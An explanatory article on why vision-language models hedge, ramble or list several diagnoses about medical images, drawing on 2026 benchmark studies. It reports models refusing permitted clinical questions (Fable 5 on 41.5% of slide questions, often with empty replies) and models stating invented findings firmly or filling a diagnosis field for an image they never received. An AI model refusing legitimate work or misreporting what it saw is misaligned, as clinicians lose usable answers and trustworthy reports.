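# Why general-purpose vision-language models give verbose, hedged, multi-option answers, and why this matters for clinical use

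## What is a vision-language model, and what do its verbose, hedged and multi-option answers look like?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and writes text. Chatbots that accept photographs are VLMs. Most are general-purpose, meaning that their developers trained them mainly on everyday images and web text and did not adapt them to medicine. A medical VLM has had further training on medical images and text, such as radiographs with their reports.

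A general-purpose VLM's answer to a question about a medical image is often hard to act on. It may describe the whole image before answering the question, weaken the finding with "may" or "cannot exclude", or name four diseases without choosing one. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe antibiotics wants to know whether the chest X-ray shows pneumonia. Thirunavukarasu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models* that VLMs are not yet widely used in healthcare, and that most early evaluations rely on proxy measures of clinical usefulness. The evidence about these answers therefore comes mostly from test datasets, and much less from use in hospitals.

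### The parts of a VLM and their training

Most VLMs have three parts. The vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers. The connector, usually a small neural network, converts those vectors into the kind that the language model uses for text. The language model, a much larger network first trained on text alone, produces the reply. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own vector. In Qwen2.5-VL, an open model described in *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the language model takes in the converted patch vectors the same way it takes in token vectors.

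The model described in *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) divides an image into patches 14 pixels square, which the connector merges in blocks of four. A radiograph of 896 by 896 pixels would therefore reach the language model as 1,024 vectors. The parts can differ greatly in size. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, joined an encoder of about 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to a language model of 743 billion, through a connector of 50 million. Some newer "native" VLMs process pixels and text in one network, without a separate encoder, but the three-part design is still the common one.

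Training usually happens in stages. First, in image-text pretraining, the encoder learns to connect pictures with words. CLIP, an influential encoder, learned from 400 million captioned images from the web. Its training moved each image's vector toward its own caption's vector and away from those of other captions (Bordes, Pang and colleagues, 2024, *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling*). Developers then join the encoder to the language model, often training only the connector at first.

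Next, instruction tuning teaches the model how to respond to questions, using example requests paired with the replies that the developers want. In preference training, people rate the model's replies, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and further training rewards the VLM for replies with high predicted ratings. Thirunavukarasu and colleagues add that AI raters can replace human raters, and that the reward can represent general quality without listing what makes a reply good.

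The boundaries between stages vary. *VIVAS* (2026) combines instruction tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) in a single final stage. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (2026), Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues describe how they trained MedGemma, Google's medical VLM. They first retrained the encoder on data that included medical images, then readapted the language model to it, and used reinforcement learning for all later image-and-text training.

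These stages shape the form of a reply as well as its content. In an extreme case reported by Lee and colleagues, the example replies contained no reasoning before the answer, and training on them suppressed the combined model's reasoning. This happened even though the training changed only the connector and none of the language model's parameters.

### How an answer comes out

A VLM writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the question and whatever it has written so far. A selection rule takes one token, adds it to the text, and the computation runs again. In the notation of Shapourian and colleagues, slightly condensed, with $v$ for the image vectors, $x$ for the question and $y_0, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of the reply:

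$$P(y_0, \dots, y_n \mid v, x) = \prod_{i=0}^{n} P(y_i \mid v, x, y_0, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on everything before it. That product has no separate factor for the diagnosis or for the reply's length.

In an invented example, a model is asked whether a film shows pneumonia, and it gives the opening token "Yes" a probability of 0.3, "No" 0.2 and "The" 0.4. A rule that always picks the most likely token starts the answer with "The", even though "Yes" and "No" have a higher combined probability. The model then continues from that word, perhaps with "The image shows a frontal view of the chest", and may answer the question three sentences later or not at all. It can also name three diseases in one sentence, because that is as valid a sequence of tokens as a sentence naming one.

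The answer ends when the selection rule picks a special end token or when the text reaches a length limit set by whoever runs the model. This limit varies widely. Lee and colleagues allowed 131,072 tokens in their main tests, whereas McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026) allowed 2,048 in *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, a study of medical images.

### One radiograph, four replies

In an invented example, a user gives a vision-language model a chest radiograph with a hazy white area (an opacity) low in the right lung and asks, "Does this radiograph show pneumonia?" Four possible replies follow.

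- *Verbose:* "This is a frontal chest radiograph. The heart is of normal size, the ribs are intact and the left lung is clear. In the right lower lobe there is an area of increased density with blurred edges. Pneumonia is an infection of the lung that commonly has this appearance. Yes, the radiograph shows pneumonia."
- *Hedged:* "The opacity in the right lower lobe may represent pneumonia."
- *Multi-option:* "Pneumonia, atelectasis or pulmonary hemorrhage."
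- *Short and committed:* "Yes, right lower lobe pneumonia."

(Atelectasis is the collapse of part of a lung.) The verbose reply gives the same conclusion as the short one, but the reader has to search for it. An answer is verbose when it could be shorter without losing information the user needs, so whether the extra detail is a fault depends on the user. Someone who wanted a full report would have a use for the remarks on the heart and ribs.

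The hedged reply is short but makes no firm claim, because "may represent" commits the writer to very little. The multi-option reply is even shorter and contains no hedging words, but it leaves the reader to choose among three conditions. A reply of "Pneumonia; atelectasis is less likely" would not count as multi-option in the sense used here, because it names two conditions but gives only one as the answer.

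A reply can also contain a disclaimer or a refusal. A disclaimer, such as "I am not a doctor, and a radiologist should review this image", is about the model's role and gives no information about the lung, so it can follow any of the four replies without changing what they assert. A refusal, such as "I cannot interpret medical images", gives no finding. One paragraph of a real reply can combine a long description, two hedges, a list and a disclaimer.

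Hedging is normal in radiology reports. An example report in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) describes a right lower lobe opacity that "may represent pneumonia" and a heart outline "likely" within normal limits. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) looks for uncertain sentences in real reports by searching for general words like "possibly" and radiology phrases such as "suspicious for" and "most consistent with". A VLM that writes "may represent pneumonia" is using a radiologist's phrase, and the phrase alone does not show whether it reflects any actual uncertainty.

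Studies often merge these kinds of answer. McLaughlin and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, sort each reply as positive, negative or "AMBIGUOUS". The last label covered ambiguous replies, replies that hedged equally between the options, and outright refusals, and the published tables count all of them as "refused". The study's refusal rates are therefore rates of non-committal answers, meaning answers that can't be mapped to one of the possible labels. The verbose reply above would not count as refused, because its last sentence is a clear yes. A reply that says "may represent pneumonia" could be labelled "positive" or "AMBIGUOUS", since the instructions given to GPT-5.1 allow either.

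*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), a study of yes/no questions in several languages, uses a model to sort replies into four categories: those that assert a proposition, those that assert its opposite, those that take both sides or attach conditions, and those that take no position. Native speakers agreed with the model's classification on 95.5% of 400 replies. The study used text questions, so that figure does not carry over to answers about radiographs, but the same categories would apply and would distinguish a refusal from an answer that takes both sides.

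### Closed questions, open questions and scoring

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a written question about an image. Closed questions have a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no for "Is the heart enlarged?" or the options in a multiple-choice question. Open questions, such as "Where is the lesion?", are answered in the respondent's own words.

VQA-RAD, one of the standard medical collections, gives some idea of what clinicians ask. Lau, Gayen and colleagues (2018, *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images*) showed 15 clinical trainees 315 images of heads, chests and abdomens and had them write questions as they would put them to a colleague. Of the questions they wrote freely, 58% were closed, and nearly all of those were yes/no. Answers were typically one word long, with a mean of 1.6 words. This is decent evidence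 that such questions call for short answers, though the study design also encouraged short answers by requiring each question to have a single correct answer that the image alone could supply.

Older systems could hardly give a verbose answer. *PeFoMed*, a study of chest X-ray models, divides medical VQA into classification, where the system picks from a fixed list of answers, and generation, where it writes free text. Classification can be scored by simple comparison, but with free text a person or program must first work out what the answer was. Even brief answers can be hard to score. If the question is which lobe a lesion is in and the reference answer is "right upper lobe", a model that writes "right lung" is partly right. Lau and colleagues reviewed such answers by hand and gave them half a point. Sellergren and colleagues declined to compare MedGemma with systems that choose from a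 limited vocabulary of answers, and cautioned that other published scores combine open and closed questions.

Scoring yes/no answers takes the least computation when done by a rule. The parser in *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark without images, checks whether the reply begins with "yes" or "no" and passes it to a second model if it does not. This works well when nearly all replies begin that way, as in *M-GATE*, where fewer than 2% needed the second model. When they don't, a rule can produce badly wrong scores. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) put yes/no questions about chest X-rays to eight systems and also tried other phrasings. With one of those other phrasings, LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical VLM, mostly returned nothing, and every "No" the scoring detected came from a sentence like "The chest No.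 is a reference number".

How the scorer handles a reply with no answer matters just as much. In Lee and colleagues' tests on everyday visual puzzles with several images, the official parser could not extract an answer from 44.5% of one system's replies, compared with 1.7% when the same questions came without the images. When the parser finds no answer, it picks one of the options at random, so a good part of that system's accuracy on those puzzles came from these random picks.

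McLaughlin and colleagues asked the small general-purpose model Gemma-3 4B whether each of 100 chest X-rays showed pneumonia, with an instruction to answer in one word. It gave 15 correct answers, one wrong answer and 84 non-committal ones. They report an F1 score of 93 if only the committed answers count and 15 if the non-committal ones count as errors. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Many evaluations try to prevent non-committal answers through the prompt. *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), for example, requests a "very short, definitive, and concise answer".

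A short, unhedged answer is easy to score but can still be worthless. In the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, all 2,513 of LLaVA-Med-7B's answers to questions with the standard phrasing were "Yes", whatever the radiograph showed, and 47.9% were correct.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model labels a hundred answers "90% sure" and about ninety are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, because a single answer is only right or wrong.

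Hedges are harder to check than percentages because someone first has to decide what they mean. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) cites earlier studies in which experts disagreed about what probability to assign to radiology phrases. Context also changes the meaning, so "probably pneumonia" and "probably pneumonia given patient history" convey different degrees of certainty.

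Suppose readers in one hospital take "may represent pneumonia" to mean roughly an even chance. If a model writes the phrase about a hundred radiographs and 95 of the patients turn out to have pneumonia, the hedge is badly calibrated because it greatly understates the probability. If another model writes "Yes, pneumonia" about a hundred radiographs and is right about 99 of them, its answers are well calibrated without any hedging, provided readers take "Yes" as near-certain. Good calibration alone doesn't make an answer useful. Where exactly half the patients have pneumonia, a model that writes "fifty-fifty" every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the doctor work out which patients have it.

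A model's hedges can be compared with its accuracy or with its internal confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) calls agreement between a model's wording and its internal confidence "faithful calibration", and distinguishes it from calibration. A model that is 95% confident internally and answers with a flat "Yes" is faithful to that confidence, but it is badly calibrated if only half of those answers are right.

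Lotfinia and colleagues found something similar on chest X-rays. They measured confidence as the probability each system assigned to its chosen answer. For wrong answers, average confidence ranged from 80.7% to 98.0% across systems. Stated confidence can also be high in text-only models. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier work in which it averaged 94%, regardless of how good the models' explanations were.

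## How often do these models fail to commit to an answer about a medical image?

The rate of non-committal answers depends heavily on the model and on the wording of the question. The fullest count comes from McLaughlin and colleagues, who tested four small models in a study published in April 2026. They found that 33% of replies were non-committal when the models could answer freely, compared with 5.5% when the prompt also included "Answer in one word". Across individual combinations of model and prompt, the rate ranged from 0 to 100%.

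### Four models and 19,200 replies

McLaughlin and colleagues paired two general-purpose VLMs, LLaVA and Gemma, with their medical counterparts, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma. Both LLaVA models have 7 billion parameters, and both Gemma models have 4 billion. The four yes-or-no tasks were to detect a brain tumor on an MRI scan, pneumonia on a chest X-ray, melanoma in a magnified photograph of a skin lesion, and invasive ductal carcinoma (a breast cancer) in a microscope image of tissue. Each task had 100 images, half with the disease and half without, so guessing would be right about half the time.

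Every model received every image with six prompts. Two were multiple-choice questions that differed only in the order of the options. One asked whether the image was normal, and another asked whether it was abnormal. The fifth asked directly, for example "Does this image contain pneumonia?", and the sixth asked the same question with a list of signs to consider. Each prompt came with and without the one-word instruction, which makes 19,200 replies in all. The models always picked the most likely next token, so differences between prompts do not come from random sampling. GPT-5.1 judged each reply as correct, incorrect or non-committal.

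The study's F1 scores combine true positives (TP, diseased images that the model called diseased), false positives (FP, false alarms) and false negatives (FN, missed cases):

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

The published tables give one score for committed replies alone and another that counts non-committal replies as errors. Apart from rounding, the second score equals the first multiplied by the share of replies that were committed. On the one-word pneumonia question, Gemma scored 93 for committed replies, but only 16 of its 100 replies were committed, so its score falls to 15 when the rest count as errors (93 × 0.16 ≈ 15). A very good score for committed replies can therefore be based on only a few answers.

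When a model gives the same answer for every image, its F1 score also depends heavily on which answer it gives. On these balanced tasks, a model that calls every image diseased scores 67 and one that calls every image healthy scores 0, although both are right half the time. LLaVA-Med's pneumonia scores for one-word answers were all either 67 or 0 because, under each prompt, it gave the same answer for all 100 X-rays.

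The paper's summary gives these averages over all tasks and prompts, in percent:

| Model | Free reply: right / wrong / non-committal | One word: right / wrong / non-committal |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 17 / 11 / 72 | 58 / 42 / 0 |
| MedGemma | 36 / 27 / 38 | 68 / 32 / 1 |
| Gemma | 45 / 35 / 20 | 45 / 34 / 22 |
| LLaVA-Med | 47 / 42 / 11 | 52 / 48 / 0 |

For three of the models, this summary does not match the paper's prompt-by-prompt tables. Those tables average to 44% right, 21% wrong and 36% non-committal for MedGemma's free replies, and to 47%, 40% and 13% for Gemma's. The detailed tables agree with one another, so they are probably more reliable. The difference is small for LLaVA, but it changes the findings for MedGemma and Gemma. In the detailed tables, Gemma's non-committal rate rose from 13% to 22% when the prompt asked for one word, whereas the summary shows it flat at about 20%.

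Gemma's average also combines large increases and decreases. The one-word instruction raised Gemma's non-committal rate from almost 0 to 24% on pneumonia and from 11% to 37% on melanoma, but lowered it from 36% to 21% on breast carcinoma. With the instruction, Gemma gave 525 of the 528 non-committal replies across all models.

### Small changes in wording

In the pneumonia task, these rates were sensitive to how the question was asked. Gemma gave 84 non-committal replies to the direct question with the one-word instruction, and 45 when the list of signs was added. It gave 6 or 1 with the multiple-choice questions, depending on the order of the options, and none with "Is this image normal?"

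Without the one-word instruction, Gemma gave no non-committal replies to the direct question. This was hardly an improvement, since its scores (50 right, 50 wrong, F1 of 67) mean that it reported pneumonia in every X-ray. It is unclear why asking for one word would make a model less committal. Part of the explanation may be that a reply of "Possibly" follows the instruction without giving a verdict.

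MedGemma showed the opposite pattern. When asked directly and left to answer freely, it was non-committal on all 100 X-rays. With the list of signs added, it committed to an answer on all 100. About nine in ten of those answers were "pneumonia", including most of the answers for healthy patients.

Option order also affected accuracy. With the one-word instruction, MedGemma was right on 56 X-rays when "Pneumonia" was option A and on 75 when it was option B. The F1 scores imply that it identified 6 of the 50 pneumonia cases in the first order and 25 in the second, with no false alarms in either. LLaVA identified none in the first order and 39 in the second, but the second order also produced 29 false alarms.

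Larger models also have this weakness. *CaseScope* (2026) tests pathology diagnosis with ten-option questions and presents each question with its options in ten different orders. The four proprietary models answered 57% to 78% of questions correctly in a single order, but only 32% to 62% correctly in all ten.

### What the one-word instruction recovered

If a model can identify the correct answer but hedges, forcing it to choose should produce mostly correct answers. If it can't, the forced answers should be right about half the time on these balanced tasks.

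According to the summary figures, the instruction gave LLaVA 41 percentage points more right answers and 31 points more wrong ones, so 57% of the recovered answers were correct, which is close to guessing. MedGemma's result was about the same in the detailed tables, with 21 points more right and 15 more wrong, or 58% correct. The summary figures for MedGemma differ from those tables, giving 32 points more right and 5 more wrong, or 86% correct, which would be good evidence that the model already had the knowledge to answer but had not committed to an answer.

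Broken down by task, the detailed tables give the following changes, in percentage points:

| Task | LLaVA: non-committal before | More right | More wrong | MedGemma: non-committal before | More right | More wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumor | 67 | 43 | 24 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Pneumonia | 68 | 39 | 29 | 27 | 26 | 0 |
| Melanoma | 78 | 39 | 39 | 53 | 27 | 26 |
| Breast carcinoma | 76 | 40 | 36 | 55 | 27 | 28 |

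On melanoma and breast carcinoma, about half of the added answers were right for both models. LLaVA did better on brain tumors, where nearly two-thirds of its added answers were right. MedGemma's pneumonia result looks remarkable because its share of right answers rose by 26 points with no increase in wrong ones.

All these subtractions assume that the one-word instruction changed only the non-committal answers, which is false for at least one prompt. When the pneumonia question included the list of signs, MedGemma committed to an answer on every X-ray with or without the instruction, yet its correct answers rose from 50 to 76 when the instruction was added. The F1 scores imply that its "pneumonia" verdicts fell from about 90 to 28, so at least 60 verdicts flipped. Part of the pneumonia gain therefore came from changes to committed answers rather than from converting non-committal ones.

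A few prompts allow a cleaner test because every free reply to them was non-committal, so the one-word instruction had no committed answers to change. For MedGemma, this was the direct pneumonia question. With the instruction, it gave 72 right answers, 27 wrong ones and one non-committal one, which is clearly better than chance. For LLaVA, it was four of the six pneumonia prompts, and 56% of the 400 answers given under the instruction were right. MedGemma's free replies to the two direct questions about breast carcinoma were nearly all non-committal (195 of 200). With the instruction, it answered 93 of the 200 correctly, slightly worse than chance.

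So the instruction did bring out some withheld knowledge, but only on some tasks, and the one-word answers give no way to tell which. A stronger model, GPT-5, gave a similar result when researchers removed the images entirely. It refused 260 of these questions in *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams. Given explicit permission to guess, it answered 250 of them and got 25% right, against about 20% expected by chance, so its refusals were well founded.

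### Larger and newer models

The experiment by McLaughlin and colleagues is useful because it changes one thing at a time, but its models are small. Because its questions are closed, it cannot show how many diagnoses a model lists when asked an open question. They also describe many of the free replies as safety-oriented, but their "refused" category does not separate these from hedged or ambiguous replies.

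*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) uses a finer scheme to classify replies to questions that an image cannot answer. It distinguishes refusals that cite missing visual evidence from two other kinds of refusal, and separately flags replies that contain both refusal language and a real attempt to answer. Applying a similar scheme to answerable medical questions would show how much of LLaVA's 72% was hedging.

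The format of the request also greatly affects how often somewhat larger open models commit to an answer. Lotfinia and colleagues asked several VLMs a short question, "Is [finding] present? Yes or No.", about 452 chest X-rays. Without an explicit request for a single word, Gemma-4-26B gave a usable answer to 54% of the questions and MedGemma-1.5-4B to 55%, while Qwen3-VL-32B answered all of them. Mistral-Small-4, with 119 billion parameters, answered 0.2%. These figures overstate the failure to commit, because the scoring only counted a verdict near the start of the reply and replies were limited to 128 tokens. Mistral-Small-4 mostly wrote explanations that reached that limit, and some of them might have ended in a clear yes or no. With the single-word request, on the main set of 2,548 questions, Gemma-4-26B left 57 unanswered and the other three models left none.

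*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) asked models for a concise answer that began with the letter of an option. LLaVA-v1.6 produced no refusals in these tests, although it was non-committal 72% of the time when it could reply freely. The request for a short answer probably also explains this difference. The most explicit refusals came from a medical model, MedGemma-27B, and the smaller MedGemma-4B often wrote that it was "not an expert".

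There is less evidence on frontier models, the most capable ones available. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Fable 5, two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, and recorded refusals as a separate outcome. Fable 5 refused 71 of 171 questions about tissue slides (41.5%) and 32 of 400 specialist exam questions with images (8%). Its predecessor, Opus 4.8, refused none of the slide questions but refused 7% of the questions in one radiology set.

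These refusals do not look like clinical caution. Okonkwo and colleagues examined 305 refusals on text-only exam questions and found that 266 contained no text, which suggests that something blocked the request before the model wrote anything. They found no pattern in the slide questions that Fable 5 refused. Their method counts only refusals, which it detects from a signal sent with the reply or from set phrases, so a reply that hedged or named four diseases would normally count as an answer.

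Consumer chatbots vary just as widely. In *An Exploratory Study*, a small test with 16 urological images, Gemini answered every image with a content-policy refusal, Copilot refused four, and ChatGPT and Grok refused none.

No 2026 test of frontier models on medical images appears to have recorded how long the replies were, how many hedges they contained or how many diagnoses they named. Studies have counted disclaimers, which have become rarer, but those counts don't measure any of these features. It is therefore unknown how often the best current models give a verbose, hedged or multi-option answer to a clinician's question.

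The closest measurement of length comes from medical VLMs that write whole reports. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared five such models with radiologists on chest X-rays from 478 emergency patients. The radiologists' reports had a median of 5 words, and MedGemma's had a median of 275. One patient had a large pneumothorax (air around the lung) that had plainly compressed the lung, but MedGemma offered a mass, infection, fluid or consolidation as possible explanations. Very short reports are customary in Korea, where the study took place, so the gap would probably be smaller elsewhere. VLMs also don't have to write long reports, since those from AIRead, a commercial model in the same comparison, had a median of 10 words.

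### Wrong findings, stated firmly

Another group of studies finds that VLMs often report, without hedging, things that are not in the image. This is nearly the opposite of the apparent excess of caution described so far.

In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and LLaVA-1.6. They asked each model for the most likely diagnosis for 180 images from their hospital's archive, 60 each from radiography, CT and MRI. They showed each image once alone and once with the patient's age, sex and main complaint. Two radiologists checked the replies for hallucinations, defined as findings that were absent from the image or mistakes about the scan type or body part.

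Only 17.3% of the 2,520 diagnoses were correct, and 74.4% of the replies contained at least one hallucination. Gemini 2.0 did best, with 29.2% of its diagnoses correct and hallucinations in 51.7% of its replies. Nearly all the hallucinations were invented findings, such as a compression fracture in a normal spine. Fewer than 5% of replies contained basic errors about the scan or body part.

The invented findings were also hard to spot from the text alone. For Gemini 2.0 and ChatGPT-4o, the radiologists judged that the described findings fitted the stated diagnosis in about 95% of cases, whether or not those findings were in the image. Giving the models information about the patient raised accuracy from 10.6% to 24.0% and reduced hallucinations from 81.4% to 67.4%, but their explanations often relied more on the patient's symptoms than on the image.

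The researchers ran these models between December 2024 and March 2025, so the accuracy figures are out of date. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* reports that scores rose from 45% for GPT-4 Turbo with Vision in 2023 to 70% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in early 2025, and that Gemini 3 Pro did better still late that year. But exam questions come with written case details, and access to the images still made no significant difference to GPT-5.1's score.

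More recent tests suggest that models still overclaim. Lotfinia and colleagues included 100 chest X-rays in which the finding named in the question was absent. The four systems that made real use of the image, three VLMs and an image classifier, reported it as present in 40% to 49% of them. In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) tested seven frontier systems on 32 difficult cases from real practice and concluded that the models "stop reading an image at the first finding". The set is small and was chosen for its difficulty, but the error they describe is committing too early.

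### How the same model can hedge and overclaim

The two sets of results cover different parts of a reply. Suppose a patient's left lung is clear, and a model asked about pneumonia writes, "There is consolidation in the left lower lobe, which may represent pneumonia, atelectasis or hemorrhage." The model states a false finding without hedging, then lists three possible diagnoses without choosing one. McLaughlin and colleagues' judge could reasonably label this reply non-committal, and von der Stück's radiologists would have recorded a hallucination.

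Each study's methods also leave out what the other measures. McLaughlin and colleagues scored only the verdict, so their results do not show when a model invented a finding but reached the right verdict. Von der Stück and colleagues counted the first diagnosis as the answer whenever a model listed several, so their results cannot show how often the models hedged or listed alternatives. When a model declined to give medical advice, they explained that the request was for research and asked again. Only one image in the study ended in a refusal, by two of the models.

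The wording of the question also matters. "What is the most likely diagnosis?" asks for a best guess, whereas "Does this image contain pneumonia?" asks for a judgment about one disease. Both studies tested LLaVA-1.6. It was non-committal in 72% of its free-form replies to the closed questions. When asked for a likely diagnosis, it gave one, but it was right 8.1% of the time and hallucinated in 82.5% of its replies.

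A model can hedge and overclaim in the same diagnosis. *Hearsay* (2026) describes a test in which models were asked to diagnose an image that was not provided and had to fill in a separate diagnosis field. In one group of requests, about the skin of a 65-year-old white man, Claude invented 94 diagnoses. In 62 of them, the explanation mentioned that the image was missing, but the diagnosis field still held an entry such as "suspicious pigmented lesion concerning for melanoma, pending dermoscopy". Hospital software that read only that field would have received 62 diagnoses, even though someone who read only the explanations would have counted those replies as refusals. In a group of X-ray requests, GPT-5.4 invented 77 diagnoses, none with any mention of the missing image.

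## How much of the problem comes from training on natural images?

Training on everyday photographs probably explains some of a general-purpose model's uncertainty about medical images. It explains much less about the form of the answers, because the same model can give a one-word reply or a long, hedged one about the same X-ray, depending on the request.

### What an encoder learns from captions

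CLIP-style training works on batches of image-caption pairs. It adjusts the encoder to reduce a loss, which is small when an image's vector is much more similar to its own caption's vector than to the others in the batch. *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (2026) gives the loss for one image, here in simpler notation:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(v, t)/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(v, t')/\tau)}$$

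Here $v$ is the image's vector, $t$ is its caption's vector, and $t'$ ranges over the vectors of all captions in the batch. The constant $\tau$ controls how much wrong captions count when their vectors are close to the image's.

Suppose a batch contains a photo of a dog and a photo of a car. The dog photo has a similarity of 0.3 to "a dog on grass" and 0.1 to "a red car". With $\tau = 0.1$, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Training can reduce the loss further by strengthening whatever features separate dogs from cars.

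Now suppose the batch contains two chest X-rays, one with pneumonia and one normal, and both captions say "chest X-ray". The two caption vectors are identical, so the fraction is 0.5 however the encoder represents the lungs. Training on this batch therefore doesn't push the encoder to distinguish diseased lungs from healthy ones. Real captions sometimes name a disease, but *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) notes that paired medical images and text are scarce.

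The same paper also points out that standard CLIP training treats every unpaired caption as a wrong match. If two patients in a batch both have pneumonia, training pushes each X-ray away from the other patient's report, even if that report describes it well. MedCLIP, a medical encoder, avoids this by using medical concepts to determine which images and texts are similar.

Training on natural images does not always hurt performance on medical images. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) tested DINOv3, an encoder trained only on photographs, without captions. DINOv3 was competitive at classifying chest X-rays and strong on CT scans, but weak on PET scans. This is probably because many signs of disease on X-rays and CT scans are changes in shape and structure, which an encoder can learn to recognize from photographs, whereas PET shows metabolic activity. These results suggest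 that photographs teach an encoder something useful about radiographs, but a VLM built on that encoder may still answer poorly.

### Gray images and small lesions

A color photograph has three values per pixel, while a radiograph has one. Developers usually copy the gray value into all three channels, which gives the encoder a valid input but no color cues. DINOv3's results suggest that the missing color is not a serious obstacle by itself.

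Lost detail is a more plausible explanation. If software shrinks a 43-centimeter-wide X-ray to 512 pixels across, each pixel covers 0.84 millimeters. A 5-millimeter nodule is then 6 pixels wide, less than half the width of a 14-pixel patch. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) found that online AI services shrink, squeeze or reject large images before the model receives them. For a very large photo at default settings, it predicts that models will misread text smaller than 10 to 13 pixels more than half the time. Its tests included no medical images, but shrinking a radiograph would remove small details in the same way.

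Resolution matters for medical encoders. On portable chest X-rays, *Boosting Medical Visual Understanding From Multi-Granular Language Learning* (2025) found clearly better results at 512 pixels than at 128 or 64. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) tested encoders without medical pretraining at up to 1,024 pixels and also found that resolution was a major factor.

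Small lesions are hard even for frontier models. In *ReVision3D* (2026), none of them found more than 13% of liver lesions under 5 milliliters. Ten of the thirteen models found at least 55% of lesions above 100 milliliters, although there were only 11 lesions that large. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026) asked models to draw a box around a target and scored its overlap with the correct box from 0 to 1. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.438 on the largest quarter of targets and 0.056 on the smallest. Models often drew a box around the whole organ instead of the lesion.

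Size and resolution cannot be the whole explanation. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) asked open models yes/no questions about single findings on chest X-rays. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, answered "no" for all 432 X-rays that showed a pneumothorax. It did no better on 100 of them at 1,024 pixels, and it missed all 144 of the largest pneumothoraces in another collection. A version of the model ten times larger found only 19 of the 432.

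### How weak evidence leaves several diagnoses open

Bayes' rule shows how poor visual features could lead to a list of diagnoses. For a disease $d$ and an image $x$:

$$P(d \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid d)\,P(d)}{\sum_{d'} P(x \mid d')\,P(d')}$$

$P(d)$ is the probability of the disease before anyone looks at the image. The likelihood, $P(x \mid d)$, measures how well the image fits that disease. The posterior, $P(d \mid x)$, is the probability of the disease given the image.

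Suppose pneumonia, atelectasis and hemorrhage are equally likely beforehand, and no other disease is possible. The prior probabilities then cancel, and each posterior is the disease's likelihood divided by the sum of the three:

| Disease | Weak evidence: likelihood | Posterior | Strong evidence: likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Atelectasis | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
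| Hemorrhage | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

When the evidence is weak, pneumonia is the best guess but is probably wrong, so naming all three diseases would fairly report what the image shows. Naming one disease is enough when the evidence is strong.

The likelihoods depend on the features the encoder extracts. If the encoder maps pneumonia and atelectasis to similar vectors, their likelihoods will be similar, even when a radiologist could easily tell the two apart. But the likelihoods can also be close because the diseases look alike on that film, and then a better encoder would not help. The calculation also assumes the model combines the evidence correctly, which real models often fail to do.

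### Where the information is lost

McLaughlin and colleagues examined the encoders in their four small models to see how well the image vectors separated diseased from healthy cases. They used the silhouette score. For one image, let $a$ be its average distance to images of the same class and $b$ its average distance to images of the other class:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

The average over all images is near 1 when classes are well separated and near 0 when they overlap. It was 0.10 for brain scans and 0.026 for chest X-rays. This means, roughly, that a brain scan was 10% closer to scans of its own class than to the others, and a chest X-ray only about 3% closer.

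This suggests that the signal for pneumonia is weak at the first stage of the model, but it does not prove that the information is missing. The score reflects every difference between images, including body size and position, so a small but reliable sign of disease may barely affect it. Even a score of 0.10 is low, yet MedGemma reached an F1 score of 83 on brain tumors. Skin images separated better than chest X-rays, but most models were near chance on melanoma. Better separation in the encoder therefore did not reliably produce better answers, which suggests that some of the information is lost after the encoder.

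McLaughlin and colleagues also tested whether the models could describe signs of disease that they failed to use in their answers. Each model described the image in detail, and GPT-5.1 then judged from the description alone whether the disease was present. If a description contained enough information for a correct diagnosis, the problem would be how the original question elicited the answer.

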